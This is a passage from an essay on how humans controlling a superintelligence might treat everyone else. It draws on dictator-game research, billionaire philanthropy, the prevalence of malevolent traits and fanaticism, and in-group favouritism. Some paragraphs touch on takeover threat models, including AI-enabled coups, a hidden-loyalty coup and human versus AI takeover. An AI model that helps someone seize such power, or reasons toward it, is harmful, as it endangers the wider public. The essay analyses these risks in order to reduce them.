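A controller could also devote a whole fortune to an ideological goal, such as spreading a religion or preserving wilderness, and consider this generous even if people alive now got very little. Even a sincere and impartial altruist might give them little, having decided that a dollar does more good creating new and happier minds than improving the lives of existing humans. The formula in the first example calculates only how much the controller gives away, not who receives it.

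Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most resources will go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, and that these may not be altruistic. They expect altruism to get a larger share than it does now, but don't think the argument shows it will get most of the total.

Herd's more modest forecast could still be right, because people's needs are finite too. Someone with an endless appetite for galaxies might also have a limited wish to see everyone fed and housed. If that wish were strong at first and faded once people were comfortable, that person would satisfy it early and spend the rest on galaxies. The second controller above gives nothing because they value selfish spending more than even the first dollar of giving. An endless appetite does not imply that preference, and probably few people value every purchase for themselves above saving a stranger's life for a few thousand dollars.

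### The dispute over the 1%

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a half-joking version of the argument in a January 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He wrote it for people in Silicon Valley who feared they would join a "permanent underclass" unless they got rich before superintelligence arrived. Alexander doubts that a few oligarchs will end up owning everything. Even if they do, he argues, the worst that could happen to his readers is owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give 10% to the less fortunate.

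The joke depends on one man's promise and on his being among the winners. Alexander argues more seriously that getting ahead would hardly matter in such a future. He imagines that people living then would be unimpressed by someone who spent these years building business software and got a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

cousin_it thinks the whole argument is wrong. Any surplus, however large, can disappear into competition between controllers, because whatever an overlord spends on ordinary people is no longer available for factories and weapons. cousin_it therefore expects competition at the top and impoverishment at the bottom, and rejects the idea that technology will bring an age without scarcity.

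Herd replied that such intense competition would probably be brief, because rivals can't put everything into weapons forever without using them. One side would win, or the rivals would settle into a stable arrangement. Even if neither happened, 1% of a rapidly growing total would give people a better material life than they have ever had.

How much a rival gains by being stingy depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose two rivals double their wealth every year, but one also gives away 1% of it each year. After 16 years the generous rival is about 15% poorer. That might not matter between two powers that can deter each other, but it could be decisive if a small lead in AI were enough to disable an opponent. After 69 years the generous rival has half as much. So a rival could keep giving away 1% in a short contest, or in a long one where a modest lead brings little advantage. cousin_it's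 objection is strongest if the contest is long and the leader can turn a small advantage into victory.

The objection has less force against a single ruler, but cousin_it raises others for that case, including that a ruler with territory to spare for his "favorite creatures" might not choose us. He could design new ones, or keep some people and discard the rest. Herd replies that a ruler with ordinary goodwill would only have to tell his AI to make life better for everyone. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because many people who are fond of dogs buy a puppy from a breeder while the shelters are full, and a ruler could be fond of people in the same way. But unlike a dog owner, who has room for one or two dogs, a ruler with galaxies could keep both the new creatures and the existing people, and would need some reason to get rid of anyone.

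cousin_it also points to Native Americans, whom the early United States did not need and treated terribly. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land, and that a ruler with a superintelligence could get resources without taking them from anyone. That is plausible for metals and energy, which are abundant in space. It is less so for the Earth itself, if the ruler happened to want it as a park or a monument.

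They also disagree about what present-day giving shows. cousin_it argues that rich societies could easily prevent much of their homelessness but don't, and that history therefore sets a low upper limit on how good people are by nature. Herd thinks this limit matters less once the wealth left over is enormous. But Herd also supports a wealth tax during the transition to superintelligence, so Herd doesn't seem to rely on voluntary generosity before the abundance arrives.

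If wealth makes slight kindness cheap to act on, it also makes slight cruelty cheap to act on, and neither growth nor the end of rivalry would solve this problem. A ruler who enjoyed humiliating people now and then could do so for no more than it would cost to help them. Herd accepts this and relies on kindness being stronger than cruelty in most people.

### How people share money in experiments

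For decades, economists have studied generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person some money and asks how much, if any, to pass to a stranger. The stranger cannot refuse or retaliate, and the two usually don't meet. The game is a very small version of the controller's position, because one person alone decides what the other gets.

In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred published dictator game experiments. The players who divided the money gave away 28.3% of it on average, and 36% of them gave nothing. If these figures carried over to controllers of superintelligence, the 1% argument would look far too cautious. But small changes to the game's rules greatly affect how much people give.

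People give less when nobody can see what they give. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in the 1990s, giving fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. People also give more when they know something about the recipient. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see their recipients and hear a little about them, the average gift rose to 52% of the money. Other economists have found that some people who share when asked would rather not be asked, and opt out of the game if they can. A controller could easily arrange never to be asked, and would be deciding for billions of people they had never seen.

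The other options people have affect their giving even more. The economist John List tested this with students at the University of Maryland in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). Both players started with $5, and one of them, the dictator, received another $5 to share or keep. Under these rules, 71% of dictators gave something. List then told a new group that they could also take $1 from the other player, and 35% gave something. When dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave something, and the median dictator took $4.50.

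If the first group had given because they cared about the other player's income, adding an option they could ignore should have made little difference. List suggests that they gave because giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, and people don't like to appear completely selfish, even to themselves. When people could also take money, keeping just their own $5 looked decent enough.

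In a final version, both players first earned their money by handling mail for a charity for half an hour. Only 6% of dictators gave anything and 28% took something, while two-thirds left both players with what they had earned. This may be the most instructive result for superintelligence, because its controllers would always have the option of taking, and the founder of an AI company would probably feel that he had earned his fortune. If controllers behaved like List's students, most would respect other people's property and give them nothing. People would keep their savings and houses, but those who had lived on wages would have no income once AI did their work.

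List's study had only 24 to 50 dictators in each version, but Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found much the same with adults from the general population. The share who gave fell from about 75% to about 35% when taking became possible, whether or not the players had clear claims to the money. Engel had reported that an option to take made no significant difference to giving across the studies he pooled. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of attempts to check published research, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found that the option reduced giving considerably, while his other results held up.

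### What happens when more money is at stake

If the abundance argument is right, people should give away a larger share as they get richer. In experiments, however, people tend to give a slightly smaller share when there is more money to divide. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants, covering the dictator game and a related game in which the recipient can reject an offer. In the dictator game, higher stakes reduced the share people gave by a small amount, 0.14 standard deviations, and by more in studies that compared very different sums.

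*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) asked people to commit part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, and the largest was about a month's pay for people of the participants' age. The share they promised fell as the prize grew, but it was still about 20% at €1,000. About as many people promised half at every prize level. Giving everything away, the most common choice in similar experiments with small sums, disappeared at high stakes.

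Ryan Dwyer and colleagues studied a much larger windfall in 2023. A wealthy couple gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and the two groups were about equally generous. This suggests that concern for reputation wasn't the main reason for their generosity, although everyone knew that researchers were recording what they did. The "other people" included friends and family, so the charitable donations are a better guide to what a stranger could expect. Those donations were about 17% of the money, close to the 20% that people promised from the €1,000 prize.

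People evidently remain generous with sums that make a real difference to them, which gives Herd some support. But the participants gave long before their own wants were nearly satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with the first controller in the example, who gives nothing until that point. They seem to have shared their good luck in some customary proportion, like the controller who gives a fixed share. However, all of this money was a windfall, and List's results suggest that people would have given less if they had earned it. An experiment with $10,000 also could not bring anyone near the point where another dollar is useless to them.

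### What rich people give away

Millionaires are somewhat closer to that point. In 2015, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy ran a dictator game with Europeans who had more than €1 million in the bank. Each received €100 to share with another person. According to *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, some were told that the recipient was also a millionaire, and others were told that the recipient earned less than €12,500 a year. On average, the millionaires gave the poor recipients well over half of the money, far more than people usually give in dictator games.

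This fits the idea that giving is easier for people who have plenty. But €100 was at most a ten-thousandth of what the millionaires had in the bank, and they could have given a poor person another €100 of their own money at any time, at exactly the same cost to themselves. If they gave the experimenters' money more readily than their own, the situation explains much of their generosity. As the title of the later article indicates, people also expect better behaviour from those of high status, and the millionaires may have been living up to that expectation.

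Billionaires' behavior is the best evidence on how great wealth affects giving from one's own fortune. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion. If it earns 5% a year after inflation, their income is $800 billion. They give away about $50 billion, or some 6% of that income, though they could give away all of it without becoming any poorer. Within rich countries, people with more money don't seem to give a noticeably larger proportion of it, and may even give a smaller one.

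If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires all had the preferences of the controller who keeps $1 billion and gives away the rest, they would keep $3 trillion between them and give away $13 trillion. They actually give about 0.3% of their wealth each year. So either their altruism is far weaker than that controller's, or they have other uses for the money that don't run out.

Billionaires' record of giving may understate how generous they would be as controllers. Many plan to give more later or in their wills, and founders often hold on to shares to keep control of a company. A single billionaire also can't end world poverty. Ending it is a moral public good, something many people want for moral reasons but none will pay for alone, and a controller with $100 trillion would not need anyone else to contribute. On the other hand, a billion dollars already buys nearly everything a person can consume.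 If running out of personal wants were enough to make people give, billionaires should already be giving more.

Many billionaires have promised more. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010, a public promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity. More than 250 donors have signed it, but only a handful joined in 2024 and 2025, and some have recently backed out, according to the economist Tyler Cowen (2026). Critics complain that most signers have yet to do what they promised (Fortune, 2026). The pledge is not legally binding, and signers who intend to give at death have not broken it.

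The investor Peter Thiel has urged signers to withdraw, and reportedly told Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, that Gates would give Musk's money "to left-wing nonprofits". This objection is about who would benefit, and growing richer would not remove it. A controller who felt the same way might keep a fortune they had no use for because they disliked the causes or people it would otherwise help.

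### What the founders of AI companies have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise of this kind in the industry, pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported the pledge again in June, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of $965 billion. In an essay that January, Amodei wrote that many rich people, especially in technology, regard philanthropy as inevitably fraudulent or useless, and he called this attitude "cynical and nihilistic" (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*).

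If they keep this promise, they will be far more generous than most billionaires. But they made it before they could easily sell their shares, so they have given up little so far. Once they can, people will see whether they sell and donate the money. That will be better evidence than any experiment, because they are some of the people most likely to become controllers and the sums will be very large.

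Even then, it will be evidence only about giving away money. A founder can give away 80% of a fortune and still decide what the company's AI does. Most philanthropists choose their own causes and can stop giving whenever they like, so recipients remain as dependent as before. Amodei doesn't expect donations to be enough. Fortune reported that he wrote in the same essay that AI will eventually be able to do everything, and that he hopes people can by then use it to restructure markets "in ways that work for everyone".

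### Which controller the evidence fits

The evidence best fits the controller who gives a fixed share. In experiments, people give even when they still have plenty of uses for the money, and the share they give changes only slightly as the sums grow. Billionaires give a few per cent of their income. The share varies with the person and the situation, so 1% is only a convenient figure. If controllers of AI gave 6% of the $100 trillion, the same share that billionaires give of their estimated income, each person would get about $720.

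There is less support for the prediction that a controller would keep $1 billion and give away the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill's reasoning might still hold at $100 trillion, and the pledges of Anthropic's founders suggest that a few people are inclined that way. But most controllers would behave like this only if people's behaviour changed greatly at a level of wealth no one has reached. Some people would fit the description of a controller who gives nothing, but most probably wouldn't. Over a third of the dictator-game players in Engel's survey kept everything, but one anonymous decision about a few dollars doesn't show that they would refuse to help anyone when it cost them nothing.

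If controllers would give away a fixed share of their wealth, people's material prospects depend much more on growth than on how generous the controllers are. After a thousandfold increase in wealth, a stingy 1% would give each person $120,000 and a more typical 6% would give $720,000, and either would end poverty if it reached everyone. Whether a controller gives anything at all matters more than how much, and averages don't help much in predicting that when there is only one controller. With 3,000 billionaires, the generous can make up for those who give nothing. A charity that one billionaire turns away can also ask another, while people who depended on a single controller would have nobody else to ask.

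## The view that the wrong people will be in control

Most of the people in the giving experiments were ordinary, but the controller of a superintelligence will probably be someone who wanted power, competed for it and won. If that competition favours ruthless people, the average person's generosity is the wrong basis for predicting what the controller will do, even if psychologists have measured it well.

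Althaus and Baumann made this selection argument at length in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They start from Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who in their view had similar personalities. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944 to be hanged from piano wire. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film of their deaths and watched it repeatedly.

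Althaus and Baumann describe such people using the four malevolent traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. People who score high on one tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists believe the traits share a common core. They call it the Dark Factor, a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense while holding beliefs that excuse it. Nearly everyone has a little of it, and plenty of people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people who have at least some of the traits to a very high degree, such as those who would kill old friends to secure their position.

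Such people may be more likely to gain power, partly because they want it more and partly because they may be better at getting it. According to *What is malevolence?*, a later report on how psychologists measure these traits and how common they are, narcissists often make a charming first impression, and people high in psychopathy tend to be bold and manipulative. Both groups may consider tactics that others would rule out as wrong.

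But some of these traits are a handicap. Psychopathy often comes with impulsiveness and is associated with imprisonment and homelessness. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but have good self-control. These people rarely get a diagnosis or a criminal conviction, so psychologists who study patients and prisoners seldom meet them.

The way people gain power also affects who gets it. In a violent revolution, anyone reluctant to murder or betray others is at a serious disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann point out that choosing rulers by lottery or by birth would put malevolent people in power as often as they occur in the population. A fierce contest could raise that rate, and a careful selection process could lower it.

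It is hard to show that a ruler's character causes atrocities, because unstable countries may produce both cruel leaders and mass killing, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less damage. This suggests that character matters, though both later Soviet leaders also governed in calmer times.

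### How common malevolent people are

Estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend heavily on how strictly psychologists define psychopathy. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2021 review by Sanz-García and colleagues, who combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults in Western countries. They estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. With a strict checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, the figure was 1.2%.

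Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary even more. In a survey of 43,093 Americans, 6.2% had at least five of the nine symptoms and said at least one caused problems in their lives. When researchers counted only symptoms that caused distress or impairment, the figure fell to 1.0%. The looser definition is probably more useful for predicting who gains power, because narcissists whose traits cause them no trouble are more likely to succeed.

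More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a short questionnaire on the Dark Factor. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them, and about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some respondents may have been careless, and others may have been thinking of one person who had wronged them. The report suggests that more people hide such feelings than exaggerate them. But wishing harm on an enemy is very different from wanting to torment strangers, and probably far fewer than 17% of people are malevolent in Althaus and Baumann's sense.

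### What selection does to the odds

Suppose 1% of people are malevolent, and each of them is ten times as likely to gain control of a superintelligence as someone who isn't. Among 10,000 people, this is like a lottery in which the 100 malevolent people hold ten tickets each and the other 9,900 hold one each. The malevolent people hold 1,000 of the 10,900 tickets, so the chance that one of them gains control is about 9%.

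The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Share of people who are malevolent | Chance of a malevolent controller if they have no advantage | If they are 3 times as likely to gain control | If 10 times | If 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 12% | 32% | 59% |

A tenfold advantage could result from a moderate difference in average malevolence between contenders for power and the public, even if most contenders were not extremely malevolent. Suppose the traits follow a bell curve and contenders are on average one standard deviation more malevolent than the public, so that the typical contender is more malevolent than about 84% of people. Then about 9% of contenders would be above the level that only 1% of the public reaches.

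Herd puts the chance that a truly horrible person gains control at 1–10%, which is not far from these figures. If 1% of people are that bad, the chance is 1% with no selection for them and 10% if they have an elevenfold advantage. But Herd means people at the far extremes of sadism or lack of empathy, who may be much rarer. If one person in a thousand is that extreme, a tenfold advantage gives a chance of 1%.

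The selection argument shows that a malevolent controller is likely only if such people are fairly common and have a large advantage, so Herd can accept it and still expect a good outcome from most controllers. However, even a 9% chance of permanent rule by someone like Stalin would be a strong reason not to let one person have control.

If the five members of a committee were chosen independently, each with a 9% chance of being malevolent, the chance of at least one malevolent member would be about 38%, but the chance of a malevolent majority would be only about 0.6%. A committee that decides by majority vote therefore looks much safer than a single ruler, but it looks much more dangerous than one if any member could seize control.

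But the members probably wouldn't be independent. They might all have come through the same ruthless contest, or one of them might have picked the others for loyalty. In the extreme case, all five are malevolent or none is. The chance of at least one malevolent member then falls from 38% to 9%, but the chance of a malevolent majority rises from 0.7% to 9%, so the committee is no safer than one person. Decent members could also improve the odds by keeping malevolent candidates out, if they could recognise them.

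### The evidence on leaders

Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. Compared with the overall rate of 4.5%, this would make psychopaths about three times as likely as other people to enter these jobs. If competition for the top positions favoured them just as strongly, their total advantage would be about tenfold. Nobody has shown that it favours them this much, and their advantage might shrink as colleagues got to know them. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which corporate psychopaths communicated well and thought strategically but managed people badly, and their subordinates rated them poorly. A study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

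The evidence on politicians is thinner. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments six questions about the Dark Factor. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5. If about two-thirds of students score within 0.6 points of their average, the gap is roughly one standard deviation, which is enough to produce the 9% in the example. However, a six-question test is crude, and students may differ from politicians in many ways besides ambition. Candidates also have good reason to make themselves look better than they are, so the true gap could be larger.

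Very powerful people rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them from a distance. Experts tend to rate US presidents as more narcissistic than the general public. They also tend to rate politicians with autocratic leanings higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism than other politicians, though Althaus and Baumann warn that these ratings may be biased. An expert who dislikes what a leader has done may infer a bad character from it, and a rating based on that conduct can't then be used as evidence that bad character caused it.

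Observers can also judge a leader too favorably. Truman thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Both men had met Stalin and had good reason to judge him carefully. If they could misread him, voters and company boards could easily misread the founder of an AI company. Questionnaires would not help much, because an intelligent person can work out which answers look good.

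Given the evidence, some selection for malevolent traits is likely. The figures on managers provide some support for an advantage of about threefold, but a tenfold advantage is mostly a guess.

### Would AI favour the same people?

Gaining control of a superintelligence may reward different qualities from winning an election or leading a revolution. The first to do it may be people who understood the technology early and realised how much was at stake. They may need less skill at charming crowds or intimidating rivals. A plotter with obedient AI would also need fewer human accomplices. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay from 2026, notes that AI might make it possible to seize power through manipulation, with little bloodshed. People who would never order soldiers to shoot might then attempt a coup, so the typical plotter would be more like an ordinary person.

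This argument is stronger for some controllers than for others. A chief executive might gain control because the company built the best AI, without breaking the law. Technical foresight might put several executives in a position to attempt the hidden-loyalty coup that Hadshar describes, but only those willing to deceive their colleagues and their country would go through with it. Heads of state and generals would have reached their positions through the older contests.

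Foresight is also not evidence of kindness. If success in AI depends more on foresight than on ruthlessness, malevolent people may lose much of their advantage, but kind people do not gain one. In the example, reducing the advantage from tenfold to threefold lowers the chance of a malevolent controller from 9% to 3%. That adjustment seems fair for someone who gained control lawfully, but doubtful for someone who seized it.

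### Would a cruel ruler stay cruel?

A malevolent person in control might still do less harm than their past suggests. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. If AI is obedient, only the case of human takeover matters.

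Davidson argues that we should think about the people who would actually seize power, and expects them to be self-obsessed and high in malevolent traits. People vary enormously in how moral they are, so the worst of those who seize power could be very bad. Some might hurt people out of sadism or revenge. Davidson also worries that human rulers would make huge mistakes, such as mishandling threats, though a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them.

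Davidson notes that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want to achieve. An idealist who is sure they can end poverty might attempt a coup as readily as a thug. A coup is therefore strong evidence that its leader has few scruples, but weaker evidence that the leader wishes people harm.

Davidson also offers a more hopeful argument, close to Herd's. People with malevolent traits often treat others badly because they gain something by it, so they might behave better once their power was secure, even if holding power did not improve their character.

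The argument works well for someone who is mainly Machiavellian. Such a person lies and betrays others to get ahead, and a ruler with no rivals no longer needs to. It works less well for a psychopath, who might stop harming people but would have no particular reason to help them. If everyone depended on the ruler for food and housing, the ruler's indifference could kill them. A narcissist would still want admiration and might punish anyone who withheld it. Hitler, Mao and Stalin, like most other dictators, devoted enormous resources to personality cults.

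A sadist wants people to suffer for its own sake, so becoming secure in power would only remove obstacles to hurting them. Hitler did not need to watch his enemies' deaths repeatedly to stay in power. But sadism might have limits. According to *What is malevolence?*, experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether their victims really suffer, but it is unknown whether they would want to cause suffering they could never see. If they would not, a sadistic ruler might torment hundreds of people rather than billions.

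Davidson's argument therefore reduces the danger without removing it. If only one malevolent ruler in four remained cruel after gaining secure power, the 9% chance in the example would fall to about 2%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and rulers who stopped being cruel might still be stingy or neglectful.

### Why a sincere fanatic may be worse

Secure power gives a ruler less reason to hurt people for gain, but not less reason to hurt them on principle. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence, to win.

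The most dangerous fanatics are closed to evidence, hate a group, and are willing to use violence. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and someone who hates a group but refuses to use violence can do that group only limited harm. Strong convictions alone do not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

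According to the essay's review of intentional mass killing since 1800, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. Those ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in events that killed more than 100,000 people. The two exceptions are Leopold's Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to rivalry between states.

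These results depend partly on which deaths were counted. The count leaves out accidental famines because its purpose was to learn what killers intended. It also starts in 1800, which excludes most of the deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people and was driven in large part by greed. And a fanatical regime may kill for ordinary reasons, as Stalin did when he removed possible rivals. Still, Nazi Germany's murder of six million Jews went far beyond what it needed to do to stay in power. A ruler who shared its aims would not abandon them once secure.

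The essay suggests that most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas a fanatic may want the whole universe to follow one creed, and would then never have anything to spare for people who reject it. Greater wealth would make such a ruler more dangerous, because it would pay for more conversion and punishment.

A selfish ruler will also usually accept a good enough bargain, while fanatics may treat any compromise as a betrayal. In 1945, for example, the Japanese government thought surrender an unthinkable disgrace and refused it even after losing its navy and air force and after an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. This stubbornness matters most while a ruler still has rivals, because people who couldn't resist the ruler would have little to bargain with anyway.

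Fanatics may also be harder to correct. Herd hopes that a ruler with an honest AI adviser would gradually give up mistaken beliefs. In the essay's hypothetical example, a superintelligence in 2040 obeys the leader of a theocratic state, who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands. To accept that his religion was false, he would have to accept that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. He might prefer an AI that defended his beliefs, and an obedient AI would do so.

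Some people say they want their enemies to suffer forever. The essay's survey covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. Respondents were asked whether we should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Of those included, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, agreed, also chose "forever" in a separate question about how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. These answers are poor evidence of what people would do, because agreeing with a strange hypothetical has no consequences and online respondents often click through surveys quickly. But a controller of superintelligence could easily carry out such a wish, so even a small share of sincere answers would be worrying.

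Fanaticism and malevolent traits often go together. The leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strong malevolent traits, while many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he had any power, which suggests he believed in it. Sincere devotion to a cause therefore does not prove good character. Screening for malevolent traits would miss a fanatic who was otherwise kind and unselfish.

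The essay estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could reasonably be called fanatics. This rough figure is based largely on surveys about support for ideological violence, and it is weak evidence of who will control AI. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan are the only authoritarian states the essay considers clearly under fanatical rule. Together they produce about 0.5% of the world's output, and none is close to building a superintelligence. The essay predicts that open societies will prevail over fanatical ones, partly because dogma leads to bad decisions and drives away talented people.

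A fanatic would therefore probably have to take over a state or company that was already ahead. Most fanatical rulers came to power through coups or revolutions. A new ideology could also spread among people who already had access to the most powerful AI, and this might not take long. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust.

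## The view that controllers will favour their own group

Ordinary people, not just fanatics, care more about some people than others. Most parents would rescue their own child before a stranger's, and most voters expect their government to put citizens first. If the controllers of a superintelligence have similar loyalties, they will care about other people, but not equally. Their own group would do very well, while outsiders would get little and might suffer if they stood in the way of something the group wanted.

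Controllers could favour their own group even if they were conscientious or generous. A head of state has a duty to serve one country, and a company's directors have duties to its shareholders, so a conscientious person in either job could regard favouritism as an obligation. A controller who gave away 99% of a fortune might still give nearly all of that money to compatriots.

### Who counts as an insider

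Suppose again that a controller gives away 6% of $100 trillion. In the table, insiders as a whole get $80 of this $6 trillion for every $1 that goes to outsiders, which is close to the ratio in rich countries' budgets. The party is about the size of the Chinese Communist Party, and the nation is about the size of the United States.

| Controller's group | Members | Each insider gets | Each outsider gets |
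|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50 | $119 billion | $9 |
| Company | 5,000 | $1.2 billion | $9 |
| Party | 100 million | $59,000 | $9 |
| Nation | 340 million | $17,000 | $9 |
| Faith | 2 billion | $3,000 | $12 |
| All biological humans | 8.3 billion | $720 | No human outsiders |

Outsiders get about the same in every case, so what matters most to any particular person is whether the group includes them. The top rows are unrealistic, though, because no relative could use $119 billion. A controller loyal only to family would soon run out of things to do for them and might spend the rest on other people. A nation can absorb far more, and a nationalist may also want it to stay ahead of others, which has no natural limit. Still, nationalism is a matter of degree. The nationalist in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* values national benefits 100 times as highly as goods that everyone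 wants, but values both.

An outsider can convert to a faith, join a party or sometimes become a citizen, but can't easily join a family. A controller whose group admits new members has a reason to press outsiders to join. If the controller's group included all biological humans, the only outsiders would be animals and any AI systems capable of suffering.

### How little it takes to form a group

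In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues looked for the smallest difference that would make people favour their own group. They asked schoolboys aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately that his guesses or taste had placed him in a particular group, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy divided money between anonymous members of the two groups and could give none to himself.

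The boys chose between fixed pairs of amounts. In one set, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or 13 to each, or 7 to his own and 1 to the other. The first option gave both recipients the most, while the last put his own group furthest ahead. The clearest pattern in the choices was that the boys tried to increase their own group's lead, even when this left their group with fewer points.

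That pattern is a problem for the argument that abundance makes generosity easy. Once insiders had plenty, a controller who merely cared less about outsiders would find it easy to help them, but one who wanted insiders to be ahead would not, because every dollar given to outsiders would narrow the gap, however rich everyone became.

People favour their own group fairly reliably. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found this favouritism in all 20 countries tested, though its strength varied. It tends to grow when experimenters remind people of loyalty or competition, and to shrink when they emphasise equality. People may show favouritism even without a group. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, described in the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), participants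 gave on average 43.1% more to someone who had made the same judgement or got the same result in a coin toss. If matching coin tosses are enough, a controller could favour people for similarities that no forecaster would think to look for.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that Tajfel's design removed everything people normally use to divide money fairly, such as need, merit and past dealings. A boy who knows only the group labels of two strangers has little else to base his decision on, and may guess that the experimenters want him to use the labels. A controller would know much more about outsiders, including how poor they were.

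### Loyalty or an expected return?

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the research on whether people cooperate more with insiders and found that they do, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations on average. If one decision about an insider and one about an outsider were picked at random, the insider would get the better treatment about 59% of the time.

The figure rose to 0.42 in games where the players depended on one another's choices and fell to 0.19 in games like the dictator game, where the recipient can do nothing in return. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. Much of what looks like loyalty may therefore be an expectation that insiders will return a favour. The smaller figure would be the better guide to a controller who needed nothing from anyone, since that controller would be in the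 dictator's position. Controllers who still had rivals would need allies, so the larger figure would fit them better.

People differ a great deal in how much they favour their own group. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* reports an experiment with supporters of rival political movements in Thailand. Among 73 supporters of the Yellow movement, 48 gave more to fellow supporters than to politically neutral people, 16 treated the two equally, and 9 gave more to the neutral people. If those proportions applied to controllers, about one in three would show no favouritism towards their own group.

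In a 2022 study, the Harvard economist Benjamin Enke and two colleagues measured how far people's concern extends. They asked Americans to divide a hypothetical $100 between a stranger and an equally well-off person closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or a fellow believer. Someone who always split the money evenly would be a complete universalist. These hypothetical choices matched real behaviour, with universalists giving less to local charities and more to global ones. Older people, men and the rich were less universalist than others, and the people most likely to control superintelligence are mostly rich men. In later work with Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, Enke put similar questions to about 64,000 people in 60 countries and found that universalism varied widely within and between countries.

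### Neglect is more common than attack

Favouring insiders and wanting to hurt outsiders are different motives, and Balliet and his co-authors found that the first explains most discrimination in cooperation games. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, tested this on people with real rivalries. They asked 395 German football fans what to do with €40, and paid six of them according to their choices. Each fan could keep the money, spend it to help fans of the same club, or spend it to help those fans by the same amount while also taking money from fans of another club. Of the fans, 23% chose the last option. They chose it about as often against ordinary opponents as against their bitterest rivals.

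In another version, fans could help only their own side or, at no extra cost, both sides. Of these fans, 35% withheld help from the other side, and the share was 60% among those facing their club's bitterest rivals.

Weisel and Böhm repeated the experiment with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Some faced supporters of a far-right party they considered immoral. Of the students in this position who gave anything, about half chose to harm the far-right supporters when they could, and 85% withheld free help. Moral disapproval seems to make outright hostility much more likely, although the students may have been reacting to what that party had done.

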